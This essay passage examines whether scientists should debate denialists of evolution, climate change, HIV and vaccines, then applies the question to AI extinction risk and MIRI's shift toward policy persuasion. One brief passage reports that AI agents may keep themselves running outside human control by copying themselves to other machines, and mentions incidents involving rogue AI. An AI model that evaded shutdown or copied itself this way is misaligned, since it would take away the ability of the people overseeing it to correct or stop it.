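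The format also favours the creationist, who can say in one sentence that even Gould denied that fossils show gradual evolution. The scientist then has to explain, to people who may know little biology, that Gould was talking about how fast species change, not whether they evolved. By then the creationist has moved on to radioactive dating. Scott named this technique of making many claims quickly the "Gish gallop", after the creationist Duane Gish. A scientist who refutes most of the claims still leaves the audience wondering about the others.

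Scott worried most about a biology teacher who had not attended the debate. She imagined a student telling this teacher, Mrs. Brown, that a neat debate had shown how weak evolution is, and Mrs. Brown then deciding not to teach evolution that year. Scientists often accept invitations to debate because creationists will otherwise call them cowards. Scott replied that creationists would mostly be saying so to their own supporters.

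She still appeared with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt and ask what else would follow if a claim were true. She also proposed a formal debate in which one speaker has ten minutes on a single agreed topic, the other has five minutes to reply, and the first gets two more. The Institute for Creation Research, where Gish worked, turned this format down whenever anyone offered it.

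In *Confronting Creationism*, Scott (2004) sets three conditions for appearing with a creationist. The topic can be whether creationism is legitimate science, or a question of law, religion or education on which people really disagree, but it should not be whether evolution is legitimate science. The format should make creationists defend their own position, as a forum at the American Museum of Natural History did in 2002. The setting should be neutral. Scott also recommended debating in writing, where both sides have room for references, but found that fewer and fewer creationists would agree to it.

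Other people can use that offer of a written exchange on one premise to test a critic's motives. A critic who wants an answer should accept it, and one who insists on a long live event instead may care more about the audience. The test isn't perfect, because some honest people speak better than they write.

Michael Shermer, who ran the Skeptics Society, took a different view. He had debated Gish, and later the creationist Kent Hovind. Shermer reported in Skeptic, the society's magazine, that two atheists who watched the second debate thought Hovind had done extremely well. In a version of that article published by the NCSE, Shermer argued that scientists have a duty to defend science against attacks, and that doing so was part of his own organisation's job. Scott would have agreed about the duty, but she and Shermer disagreed about whether public debates were a good way to carry it out.

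It is hard to tell how well refusing to debate worked. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who said that God created humans in their present form fell from 44% in 1982 to 37% in 2024, but falling religious belief could easily explain that slow decline. Creationism's biggest defeat in those years came in court in 2005, when a school board in Dover, Pennsylvania, had to defend its policy on intelligent design, the claim that living things are too complex to have evolved unaided. Lawyers cross-examined Michael Behe and other witnesses for days, and the judge ruled that the board could not promote the idea in science lessons. The trial met all of Scott's conditions. It had a narrow question, strict rules and a neutral setting, and nobody could pile up claims faster than the other side could answer them.

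### Bill Nye against Ken Ham

In February 2014 Bill Nye, an American television presenter known as "the Science Guy", debated Ken Ham, who runs the creationist ministry Answers in Genesis. Windypundit's *How Bill Nye Debates Creationism* (2014) quotes Nye's account of flying to California beforehand so that Scott and her colleagues could coach him in detail.

Ann Reid and Glenn Branch, who by then led the NCSE, still told other scientists not to copy him. Their article in The Scientist, *Confronting Creationism*, repeats Scott's points about legitimacy, the gallop and the money that sponsors raise. It adds that a debate misrepresents how scientists settle disagreements, and that it casts the scientist as an opponent of religion even though scientists of all faiths accept evolution. They also cite a 2007 survey that found one in eight American public high school biology teachers presented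 creationism as scientifically credible and six in ten played evolution down, so the pressure on Mrs. Brown was real. Yet they grant that Nye's performance "may not have hurt science", because he had prepared thoroughly and was a brilliant entertainer, which few scientists are.

The Scientist puts the audience at about 3 million and doubts that the debate changed many minds. Ham said a few weeks later that the publicity had helped raise money for a full-size replica of Noah's ark, which opened in Kentucky in 2016. Ham had an obvious reason to advertise his success, but his account fits Scott's warning about who profits.

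The audience may have been much smaller. Morin gives a figure of nearly 750,000 in *To debate or not debate*. Morin also tested whether reading such debates does harm. In the experiment, 208 students at an American university answered questions on seven-point scales before and after reading part of a real debate. Each extract included a sentence saying that scientists broadly agree.

| Topic of the debate | Students | Their own belief | Their certainty that scientists agree |
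|---|---|---|---|
| Human-caused climate change | 83 | No clear change | No clear change |
| Human evolution | 55 | No clear change | Rose from 4.13 to 4.64 |
| Safety of genetically modified food | 69 | Rose from 4.10 to 4.48 | Rose from 4.45 to 5.03 |

Students did not move towards the sceptic on any topic, and the sceptic's described role (scientist, politician, religious figure or head of an organisation) made no detectable difference. Their trust in scientists did not change either. This is some evidence that not every debate does damage. But the students read a short text alone in a computer room rather than sitting in a hall full of Ham's supporters. Every group also read a debate, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. Morin concluded that debate can inform people, but that scientists may have better uses for their limited time when a subject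 is already tied to politics or religion.

### The climate letter and the BBC

In August 2018 *The Guardian* printed a letter from 60 British writers, politicians and academics, headed by the environmentalist Porritt and two members of parliament, Lucas and Lewis. The signatories would no longer debate or share a platform with anyone who denied that humans are changing the climate. They said that setting a lobby against an overwhelming consensus creates a "false equivalence". They accepted that people may challenge the consensus "with better science", and did not want to stop anyone from speaking. They also offered to debate what to do about climate change, which they considered the more urgent question. Few of them were climate scientists, so the letter was mainly a decision by campaigners about their own time and reputation.

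Less than two weeks later the BBC told its journalists that they did not need a "denier" to balance a report on climate change. Richard Murphy, who had signed the letter, was delighted. Tax Research UK's *A campaign win* (2018) gives "massive credit" to Rupert Read, another signatory. In *The BBC admits it got climate wrong*, McGuire and Simms (2018) spread the credit more widely, describing the letter as an "interviewee strike" that followed years of criticism. The BBC Trust had reviewed the broadcaster's science coverage in 2011, the BBC's complaints unit had censured the *Today* radio programme, and the regulator Ofcom had ruled against the same programme in 2018.

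*BBC issues internal guidance on how to report climate change* (Hickman, 2018) links the guidance to the Ofcom ruling. In August 2017 *Today* had let Nigel Lawson, a former chancellor who chaired a climate-sceptic lobby group, make false claims without enough challenge. The BBC apologised, and Ofcom published its ruling the following April. The email announcing the guidance mentioned neither Ofcom nor the letter. It cited a summer of heatwaves, several climate stories due that autumn, and young people who wanted more coverage. The BBC was also offering all editorial staff a one-hour training course, which probably took more than two weeks to prepare. The regulator had more power over the BBC than 60 potential guests did, though their letter may have sped up the change or made the wording firmer.

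The guidance did not ban anyone either. It compared an outright denier to someone who denies the score of a football match after the referee has given it, but said a denier might still appear if a knowledgeable interviewer challenged them. Sceptics could also take part in debates about how fast the climate will change or what governments should do. Journalists were to tell the audience which organisation a guest represented, whether the guest spoke with scientific authority, and possibly who funded the organisation. The BBC therefore judged claims more than people, and a guest who was unsuitable for a discussion of whether humans are warming the planet might still be suitable for one about carbon taxes.

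This kind of refusal works only if the host wants the person who refuses to appear. A well-known politician can pressure a producer by staying away, but if an unknown researcher stays away, the producer will invite someone else.

### What years of rebuttal do to scientists

Debates can also change the people who take part. *Seepage*, a 2015 paper by Lewandowsky, Oreskes and colleagues, argued that contrarian claims had affected climate scientists' own work, even among scientists who knew the claims were false and were rebutting them. It proposed three psychological causes. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may play down a danger to avoid fitting the label. A well-publicized minority view may convince members of the majority that few people agree with them, so they keep quiet. And people usually think propaganda affects others more than themselves, which leaves them off guard.

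Temperatures rose more slowly than usual for about fifteen years from 1998, and contrarians said that warming had stopped. Climate scientists responded with many papers and special journal issues about the supposed "pause" or "hiatus". They had not made a comparable effort to explain "catastrophic" warming when temperatures rose unusually fast over an earlier fifteen-year period. Lewandowsky and colleagues took this difference as a sign that critics had influenced which questions scientists asked.

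Richard Betts, a climate scientist at the British Met Office, disagreed. He said that scientists had studied short-term variation for years, that governments increasingly wanted forecasts for the coming decade, and that the fading of a volcanic eruption's cooling effect easily explained the rapid warming after 1992. Lewandowsky, in *Voices from the climate community on "seepage"*, replied that the paper's period of rapid warming ran until 2007, too long for the eruption to explain. He also quoted several recent papers whose opening lines treated the slowdown as a puzzle. These quotations show how some scientists framed their work but not why, and governments' demand for forecasts could account for some of them.

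In *Seepage*, a summary of the paper on Shaping Tomorrow's World, Lewandowsky accepts that research on the slowdown taught scientists more about how temperatures vary from decade to decade, and that all of it confirmed that warming was continuing. So the critics may have provoked useful research while spreading a misleading word. The other harms are harder to dispute. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, told Lewandowsky that attacks on his public statements probably caused him to water them down. Kevin Trenberth, a lead author for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, thought that one purpose of the attacks was to waste scientists' time.

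Refusing debates does not fully protect against this. Critics can call scientists alarmists whether or not the scientists reply, and a scientist who has never debated a contrarian can still pick up the word "hiatus" from a newspaper.

### Most of the audience is not dismissive

Another reason for climate communicators not to concentrate on deniers is that there are few of them. In 2009 researchers at Yale and George Mason universities divided Americans into six groups. SOCAN's *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2023* lists them, from the Alarmed, who worry most, through the Concerned, Cautious, Disengaged and Doubtful to the Dismissive. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why you should talk about climate change* reports that the Dismissive were 9% of the public in December 2018.

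In Scientific American's interview *Why People Refuse to Believe Scientists*, the atmospheric scientist Katharine Hayhoe advises scientists to talk to people who are unsure or not paying attention, who far outnumber those who reject the science. People constantly ask her to explain the facts to a father-in-law or a congressman, but she says this almost never works because such people have built part of their identity on rejecting the science. She still thinks it is worth answering a dismissive person in public, but only to show everyone else that scientists have answers.

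Hayhoe thinks the dismissive can still be reached in some ways. John Cook, who founded the website Skeptical Science, could not persuade his father to accept climate change with arguments about carbon dioxide. Then his father installed solar panels because a rebate made them cheap, saved money, and later told Cook that climate change was probably real and that he was doing his part.

The groups also want different information. *Global Warming's Six Americas, Fall 2024* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and Rosenthal) found that the Alarmed and the Concerned mostly ask about solutions, while the Cautious and the Doubtful ask about causes and evidence. Uninformed doubters may therefore be a good audience for an explanation, even if the firmly dismissive are not.

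Between 2014 and 2024, the Alarmed grew from 15% to 26% of Americans, while the Dismissive stayed about the same. Hayhoe's advice would lead us to expect this, but the trend doesn't show that the advice worked. If communicators mostly leave the Dismissive alone, that group's share may hold steady because nobody is trying to persuade them. Other surveys show less progress. NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026) reports that 48% of Americans attribute global warming mostly to human activity, and that such figures have barely moved in a decade. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (Leiserowitz, Kotcher and colleagues, 2026) reports 59% from a differently worded survey, in which 25% still believed that scientists disagree a lot about whether warming is happening.

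### When the dismissive hold office

A count of dismissive people also doesn't measure how much power some of them have. Hayhoe joked in 2017 that most of them seemed to be clustered in Washington. In July 2025 the US Department of Energy published a report by five scientists and economists who had long criticised mainstream climate research. One of them, Ross McKitrick, had attacked the hockey stick graph. The government wanted to use the report to help repeal the "endangerment finding", the legal basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases. *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE* (Curry, 2025) reproduces the foreword, in which Energy Secretary Chris Wright says that the media exaggerate climate change, calls for "open, respectful, and informed debate" and invites public comments.

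This time climate scientists did answer. In remarks published by KVIA, a Texas television station, Dessler said that the report's backers had no hope of winning the argument and only wanted to create the impression that there was one, as tobacco companies once did. By Gould's reasoning, he should have ignored the report. Instead, he and Robert Kopp of Rutgers University organised a 459-page rebuttal by 85 contributors. Dessler and Kopp (2025) argue in *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* that the evidence of danger had only grown stronger since the original finding in 2009. Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025) noted that the rebuttal could easily appear in lawsuits over the repeal.

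Lawsuits are a good reason to depart from a policy of silence. If nobody answers an official report, a judge may read it unchallenged, whereas a detailed written reply gives the other side's lawyers something to cite. Scott's objections to live debate don't apply to written documents, because critics have weeks to check the claims. Pielke, in *Science is Not Team Sport*, criticised both documents as poor scientific assessments written by opposing teams, but praised Dessler and Kopp for responding quickly and thought science gains from such exchanges.

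The government repealed the finding in February 2026 despite the rebuttal, relying mainly on legal arguments about its powers. The rebuttal may still have made the scientific case for repeal less attractive to the government's lawyers.

### AIDS denial in South Africa

AIDS researchers debated the cause of the disease early on. In 1987 the virologist Peter Duesberg argued that HIV does not cause AIDS, and in 1988 *Science* printed an exchange between him and three researchers who thought it did. By the late 1990s, combinations of drugs that suppress HIV had sharply reduced AIDS deaths in rich countries, which would be hard to explain if HIV were harmless.

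President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa reopened the question in May 2000, when his government convened an advisory panel of about thirty people, including Duesberg, other denialists and leading AIDS researchers. By joining, the researchers made the panel look more respectable, but if they had refused, the president would have heard only the denialists. The members could not agree, and the panel's 2001 report contained separate recommendations from the two camps.

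More than 5,000 scientists and doctors signed a reply, the Durban Declaration, which *Nature* published in July 2000. It called the evidence that HIV causes AIDS "clear-cut, exhaustive and unambiguous". The signatories were telling the wider public how one-sided expert opinion was, rather than trying to win over Duesberg. A panel with two camps had hidden that imbalance.

Mbeki did not change his mind, and the government kept delaying treatment. Activists got further through the courts. The Treatment Action Campaign won a 2002 ruling that the state must provide nevirapine, which helps prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies, and the cabinet approved a national treatment programme in 2003. But the health minister was still recommending beetroot, lemon juice and garlic until 2008, according to the neuroscientist Matthew Nolan's Scientific American essay *Dissent in Science Is Essential--up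 to a Point*.

Nolan also cites an estimate that the government's policies led to more than 300,000 deaths. The best-known calculation is by Pride Chigwedere and colleagues (2008), in *Estimating the Lost Benefits of Antiretroviral Drug Use in South Africa*. They compared the number of people who received the drugs between 2000 and 2005 with the number whom the country could reasonably have treated. By 2005 the government was reaching about 23% of those who needed treatment. Chigwedere and colleagues assumed that it could have started with 5% in 2000 and reached 50% by 2005, which was still well below what neighbouring Botswana and Namibia achieved. The difference over the whole period came to about 330,000 people. Treatment would have given each of them 6.7 more years of life on average, so the loss was

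330,000 × 6.7 ≈ 2.2 million years of life.

They added 1.6 million years for 35,000 babies born with HIV whom nevirapine could have protected, making 3.8 million in all.

The total depends heavily on the assumed 50%. It would be smaller if the clinics could have managed only 40%, and much larger if they could have matched Botswana. The estimate also measures the harm of delayed treatment, not the harm of the panel. Mbeki had doubts about HIV before he appointed the panel, so it was partly a result of his views. The panel gave those views official standing, but nobody can say how many of the 330,000 would have received treatment if every mainstream scientist had refused to attend.

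In 2006 a group of scientists and activists started the website AIDSTruth. They refused to debate denialists, on the grounds that scientists had settled the question long ago, but published detailed answers to the denialists' claims. They stopped updating the site in 2015 because they thought denialism was dead as a political force. The website probably deserves only a little of the credit, because Mbeki had lost power in 2008 after a struggle inside his own party, and his successors expanded treatment rapidly.

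Nolan recalls that in 1972 John Yudkin blamed sugar more than fat for rising obesity, and that other nutrition scientists shunned him for the rest of his life. Nolan thinks Yudkin was right. Nutritionists had much weaker evidence about fat than AIDS researchers had about HIV, so they took a bigger risk by refusing to listen.

### Vaccines, and the debate that Hotez refused

In 2016, the World Health Organization's European office advised health officials who have to face a "vocal vaccine denier" in public to treat the general public as their audience and not to try to convert the denier. It also advised them to correct what the denier says and point out the technique behind it. Two psychologists in Erfurt later tested both methods with some success.

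In June 2023, Peter Hotez, a vaccine scientist in Texas, had to decide whether to debate Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who was running for president and had spent years claiming that vaccines cause autism. Kennedy had just talked at length on Joe Rogan's podcast, one of the most popular in the world. When Hotez criticised the episode, Rogan offered $100,000 to a charity of Hotez's choice if he would debate Kennedy on the show. Other people raised the sum to more than $1 million. Hotez refused, but said he would gladly come on by himself. Some years earlier, he had spoken with Kennedy privately at length without changing Kennedy's mind.

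Hotez's offer to appear alone addressed much of the problem well. Millions of people had already heard Kennedy, so silence would not have protected them, and Hotez could have corrected the claims without facing a rapid string of new ones. But critics could still call him a coward, and they had a far larger audience than a creationist writing to a local newspaper.

Kennedy ended his campaign in August 2024 and endorsed Donald Trump, who won the election and nominated him as health secretary. The Senate confirmed him by 52 votes to 48 in February 2025. That June he dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines and chose replacements. In December the new committee voted to stop recommending a hepatitis B vaccine at birth for every baby. In January 2026 the government cut the number of diseases it recommended vaccinating all children against from 17 to 11.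 Medical organisations, including the American Academy of Pediatrics, fought his changes in court.

People who favour debate can argue that the refusal helped Kennedy, because it let him present himself as someone experts were afraid to face, and listeners who had heard three hours of his claims didn't hear an expert rebut them. People who favour refusal can argue that a debate would have helped him more, by putting him on equal terms with a leading scientist before an even larger audience, in the format that suited him best.

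Kennedy's Senate hearings offer some evidence about whether a debate would have kept him out of office. Before the vote, senators questioned him in public for two days under rules that gave him little chance to make claims faster than they could be answered. Bill Cassidy, a doctor and strong supporter of vaccines, pressed him to say that they do not cause autism, then voted for him after receiving assurances about vaccine policy. If hostile questions from a doctor with a deciding vote did not stop Kennedy, a podcast debate eighteen months earlier probably would not have either. But the hearings came after an election, when party loyalty was strong, and a debate in 2023 might have reached voters before their loyalties were fixed.

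### Great Barrington

The Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020 urged governments to protect old and vulnerable people from Covid-19 while everyone else went back to normal life. Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard wrote it, and they were much better informed about their subject than Kennedy was about his. Four days after it appeared, Francis Collins, the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), emailed Anthony Fauci and other colleagues, calling the three "fringe epidemiologists" and asking for a "quick and devastating published take down" of their premises. The email became public in December 2021. Bhattacharya became director of the NIH in 2025.

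Collins did want somebody to answer the declaration. Mill would have asked for a published rebuttal, and other scientists soon provided one. The John Snow Memorandum, which appeared in *The Lancet* that month, argued that nobody knew how to shield the vulnerable while the virus spread freely among everyone else. This was a serious objection to a specific premise of the declaration. But Collins dismissed the three scientists themselves by calling them fringe, and before anyone had written a reply, he had decided it should be devastating.

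The declaration also combined two questions. The first, how many people would die if the virus spread freely, is a question for epidemiologists. The second, whether closing schools was worth the harm to children, also depends on values, on which epidemiologists have no special authority. Health officials could reasonably say that most experts rejected the plan, but that did not settle the second question, and the evidence on both was less than a year old. Treating the three like creationists was therefore a mistake, even if their plan would have failed.

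It is less clear that the mistake put Bhattacharya in charge of the NIH. He often spoke of the email afterwards, and it helped make him a hero to people who thought the authorities had silenced critics. But the declaration had influential supporters from the start, and the three scientists who wrote it met the US health secretary the day after they launched it. By 2024 many voters also resented lockdowns and school closures for reasons unrelated to the email. A public debate in 2020 might have given Bhattacharya less of a grievance but more fame, and nobody can say which would have mattered more.

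AIDSTruth and Hotez both refused to debate critics of mainstream science, but AIDS denialism faded in South Africa while Kennedy became US health secretary. In both countries, a change of leader had more effect than anything scientists said or declined to say. A community worried about its own critics may therefore learn more by asking who is likely to gain office, and what those people have heard, than by asking who won the last argument.

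### Whether the comparison holds for existential risks

When Gould advised against debating creationists, biologists had more than a century of evidence for evolution from fossils, anatomy and genetics. AIDS researchers could point to patients who recovered on antiretroviral drugs. Both groups' best reason for refusing was that a debate would make a settled question look open. That reason doesn't apply to the risk of extinction from AI, because specialists still disagree about it.

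Trötzmüller, who interviewed sceptics, considered a follow-up project like Cook's Skeptical Science, which rebuts myths about the climate. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum doubted that this was the right model, arguing that a campaign to educate sceptics suits a mature field with a high degree of consensus, while a young field with little consensus advances more by engaging them constructively. Another reader added that it isn't clear who the experts on AI risk are. AI researchers are perhaps the best choice, but their job is to improve particular systems, not to forecast where the whole technology will lead.

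The history of evolution supports this argument. Darwin engaged with his critics when his theory was new. In 1867 Fleeming Jenkin, an engineer, published a review arguing that a useful variation in a single animal would soon disappear as its descendants bred with ordinary ones. Darwin had no good theory of heredity to answer him with, and he changed later editions of *On the Origin of Species* partly in response. He told a friend that the review had been more useful to him than any other. Biologists solved the problem only after they rediscovered Mendel's work on inheritance in 1900. If Darwin had followed Gould's policy, he would have missed a real gap in his theory because the person who noticed it was not a biologist. However, Jenkin was an informed critic who had read the book closely, so his example is weaker evidence for engaging critics who have read nothing.

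The science is also more mature for some existential risks than for others. Astronomers can calculate the paths of large asteroids and estimate how often they strike, so someone who denies that impacts happen is in much the same position as a creationist. Nobody can make a similar calculation for a hostile superintelligence.

Doctors and climate scientists could also learn from harm that had already happened. Parents who doubt that measles is dangerous can look at what happens when vaccination rates fall. South Africa survived its government's mistake, so Chigwedere and colleagues could count the years of life lost, and later governments could treat people properly. Nobody could do either after extinction, so the community can't wait for events to discredit its critics. Persuading people in advance therefore matters more than it did for AIDSTruth. Critics can't rely on events to prove them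 right either, since people who predict a catastrophe can always say that it hasn't come yet.

Refusing to debate would also have suited the community's opponents. For years most AI researchers thought worries about superintelligence belonged in science fiction. They could have used Gould's reasoning to decline, on the grounds that a debate would make the people who raised those worries look respectable. People who warned about AI gained a hearing partly because some established researchers were willing to argue with them.

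The community can still treat some claims as settled. The BBC's guidance separated the question of whether humans are warming the planet from how fast. Likewise, a safety researcher can decline to debate whether AI systems ever pursue unintended goals but still debate what more capable systems would do.

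## How groups worried about AI have divided their effort

In 2013, Wei Dai complained that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) left criticism unanswered, and someone on its side replied that answering took too much time. Ten years later, MIRI made persuading outsiders its main work. Others who also fear an AI catastrophe have worked mostly out of public view. Both choices depend on guesses about what research can still achieve and who is willing to listen.

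### From research to persuasion

MIRI described its history in a January 2024 strategy update. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later concluded the assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to making such an AI safe. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who might help. It then did theoretical research on intelligent agents, and in 2017 it added a programme with more engineering. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, wrote that the 2017 push had "largely failed".

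Until then, MIRI had roughly followed the order Toby Ord recommended in 2014, with movement building early and specialist research later. It then went back to persuasion, although its researchers thought time was short. In a poll of most of them in autumn 2023, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away.

MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and it had found politicians and the public more willing to listen than it expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide halt was the most visited page on *TIME*'s website for a week in 2023. Malo Bourgon, who became MIRI's chief executive that year, attended a Senate forum where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone for their probability of doom. In the model that multiplies the chance of finding a solution by the chance of adoption, MIRI now thought a solution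 was less likely to be found but more likely to be adopted.

MIRI wrote that its new plan, policy work, seemed very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to. If research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, a researcher gives up almost nothing by spending a day explaining the danger to a senator's staff, so opportunity cost favours talking to people.

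One reader of the update thought the pessimism was wrong. If so, the policy is much harder to defend. The reader guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to the technical problem, and that many of them started from similar assumptions. The reader compared them to the nineteenth-century physicists who searched for the ether for decades because they all took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. If the comparison is fair, the field needs researchers who think differently, and MIRI is more likely to find them among informed dissenters than among its supporters.

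Lisa Thiergart, a member of MIRI's staff, dissented in a footnote to the update. She thought MIRI's long-run advantage was still research, and that the field lacked technical evidence for government scientists, regulators and decision makers in AI companies more than it lacked philosophical arguments for the public. She also doubted that substantial regulation would come within one to three years. Almost three years later, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) still described a strong American law on the most advanced AI as a prospect for 2027.

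### MIRI's audiences

Gretta Duleba, then MIRI's communications manager, explained its new approach in May 2024. MIRI wants to convince the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide, because it believes nothing less will prevent extinction. Its main audience is policymakers and their staff. It also wants to reach their advisers, particularly those with experience in national security, and the general public, since elected politicians want to please voters. It does not expect to convince a large majority of AI experts, and does not think it needs to.

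Most of what MIRI writes for these groups is introductory. It also wants to keep talking to very technical people, partly because they are its most persuasive supporters and the hardest for a charismatic opponent to win over. Duleba's more important reason was "putting ourselves on trial", because she thought only technical audiences could hold MIRI to a high standard. This reason is consistent with Mill's views, but MIRI gets the benefit only if it answers the technical people who disagree with it.

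MIRI's staff found that journalists and the public keep asking the same questions, and listed the couple of dozen most common. Most are about as difficult as why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI. The staff said that answering that one doesn't require a research background. This undermines the premise that the people who answer critics would otherwise do the direct work. Duleba's experience of hiring supports the same conclusion, because it seemed easier to explain AI risk to a good writer than to teach good writing to someone who already understood the risk.

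Specialisation did not remove the shortage of time. MIRI's communications team was small, and Yudkowsky's time and energy were already in short supply, so MIRI hoped to find another spokesperson. It also chose to put most of its early effort into what it calls "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, before turning to "wave" content, which follows the news. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024) lists a new website, a book and an online reference among the projects it was considering.

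For the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's communications team assembled online resources that include a page of common questions for each chapter. In *Resources for Introduction*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect anyone to read all of them. They suggest looking up a particular objection, and submitting a question if something important is missing.

A reviewer for Lawfare, which covers law and national security, noted the book's "extensive online resources to address objections" but considered its thesis unproven. The reviewer thought Yudkowsky and Soares had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a hostile AI would defeat humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. MIRI can explain its opinion on each of these questions on an answer page, but more explanation won't settle them.

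Even a common question may need a new answer as the technology changes. In late 2026 MIRI published another reply to the suggestion that someone could simply pull the plug, this time because AI agents may soon be able to keep themselves running outside human control. An agent that can copy itself to other machines is harder to shut down than a 2023 chatbot, which ran on a company's own computers.

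### Whether MIRI answers its strongest critics

An informed dissenter who replied to the communications strategy put the chance of human extinction from AI this century below 20%, and said that several people at MIRI put it above 80% without a global pause. Like Barnett and his co-founders in 2025, the dissenter complained that MIRI's arguments rarely yield predictions that people could check before the catastrophe.

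Another reader replied that people can foresee an outcome without knowing the path to it, as when scientists predict the climate in 2100 but not the weather in two months. Someone else pointed out that those scientists also predict the climate in 2040 and 2070, and that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where it will appear on the way. So it is fair to ask MIRI for some predictions about the years before a catastrophe, though not about everything. A list of common questions from journalists would not have produced this exchange.

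One critic said newcomers would notice that MIRI tends to ignore its strongest opponents, and was puzzled that its full-time staff seemed to be losing arguments to people who post in their spare time. The critic half-seriously suggested that MIRI hire an intern to argue online for 40 hours a week and fire the intern after any embarrassing mistake.

A defender answered that MIRI had perhaps published more exchanges with its critics than almost any other organisation in the field. The defender also thought MIRI should prioritise "curious and important newcomers", such as undecided national security officials. MIRI's staff accepted a related criticism, acknowledging that MIRI had not been very good at explaining its research, partly because it had deliberately kept some of the work secret. They wanted to do better, but it was not their highest priority.

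Officials probably ask different questions from researchers, as the defender said, but they also consult other experts. Companies that oppose a halt can bring the best technical critics they can find to a congressional hearing. An official who knows only MIRI's introductory answers would then first hear the strongest objections from an opponent. So answering a strong critic in writing beforehand also helps MIRI with the policymakers it most wants to reach.

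MIRI has since faced objections in public, as Soares did at Harvard. At Yale, Bourgon was due to debate Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, on whether to ban superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that a travel delay kept Ball away, so the event became a conversation with Bourgon alone.

Other organisations can direct onlookers to the best objections with very little effort. *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a reference page for a video by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, lists further reading from Yudkowsky and Soares alongside critiques of their book by Joe Carlsmith, William MacAskill and the founders of Mechanize.

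### Work behind the scenes

Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI before Soares and later oversaw AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, puts much less weight on public argument, which he thinks may be necessary but is only a small part of the work. He thinks most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI has come from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the European Union's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, and export controls on chips.

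He holds this view even though, on his own judgement, he has thought since 2010 that superintelligence built under anything close to current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone. He is less sure when he takes other people's opinions into account. He also thinks people who agree with Yudkowsky should make their case loudly and repeatedly, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest barrier to reducing the risk.

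MIRI might not count all of Muehlhauser's examples as progress. Duleba worried that ordinary politics would turn most safety laws into ineffective compromises, in which case even many such laws might do little to prevent extinction. Muehlhauser also acknowledges that writings on AI risk had influenced many of the people behind these measures years earlier. For example, an export rule drafted in 2022 may look like the result of quiet work, but it might not exist if its drafter hadn't read an essay in 2014.

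Quiet work also involves a great deal of engagement with critics. People who draft a code of practice have to answer company lawyers and officials, some of whom have power over the result but have never read the case for AI risk. These exchanges have no audience, so they avoid the harm to onlookers that Aird described, but they don't build the political will that Muehlhauser considers the main thing missing.

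Muehlhauser said public argument could achieve only so much because the evidence was unclear, AI had automated very little of the economy, and its failures had caused few deaths. Some of this has changed, and people who argue in public now have more to cite. By late 2026 MIRI could point to a series of incidents involving rogue AI, and to calls from company heads and more than a thousand employees for a possible slowdown.

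### Hostile critics

People who work quietly let others describe them to the public. In late 2023, a participant in a discussion among effective altruists argued that the movement had left hostile critics unanswered for too long. The main example was Émile Torres, a philosopher and former member of the movement who had attacked it in prominent publications, including the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The participant thought that replying earlier to Torres's inaccurate claims could have limited the damage. Instead, in the participant's view, potential allies on AI policy had come to think the movement was evil. Open Philanthropy was facing a new wave of criticism, and the participant feared that it would try to ignore that too.

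Another participant doubted that rebutting Torres would have helped, because researchers concerned with the present harms of AI already had a grievance. They thought that people worried about extinction ignored those harms and made some of them worse. The participant said that people worried about extinction had given almost no support to Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who left Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models. The person who wanted more rebuttals agreed that the hostility was older than Torres's criticism, and thought that supporting Gebru might have been a very easy way to show solidarity.

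The experiments in Erfurt suggest that replies would have helped readers who were hearing Torres's claims for the first time. They provide much less evidence about researchers who already resented the movement for other reasons. A rebuttal that corrects a false statement about what effective altruists believe can't make up for failing to support a colleague.

The person who doubted rebuttals wanted the two groups to work together, and imagined a council on which 30% of members care most about present harms and 30% about extinction. Neither group can pass anything alone, but their combined 60% can pass a bill that addresses both concerns. Someone asked what such cooperation would mean in practice. Friendly words change little, and money spent on present harms might do more good elsewhere. The example applies better to votes than to money, because a group may give up very little by supporting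 the other's half of a bill.

Answering critics can also take more time than planned. In late 2024 Muehlhauser posted a short correction of what he saw as misconceptions about Open Philanthropy's AI grants, and said he would not have much time for comments. Readers questioned him anyway, and he confirmed that Good Ventures, the foundation that had long supplied most of the money, did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI policy. This was useful to anyone planning to start such a group. A reader also noticed that a list of Open Philanthropy staff and grantees who had criticised AI companies wrongly included journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded.

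Other parts of the thread were less productive. Muehlhauser and one reader disagreed about whether Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. The reader offered to bet on it, but Muehlhauser said he would rather not spend more time on it. He might have got most of the benefit by answering direct questions and correcting errors, without arguing about the percentage.

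### Methods between silence and answering everyone

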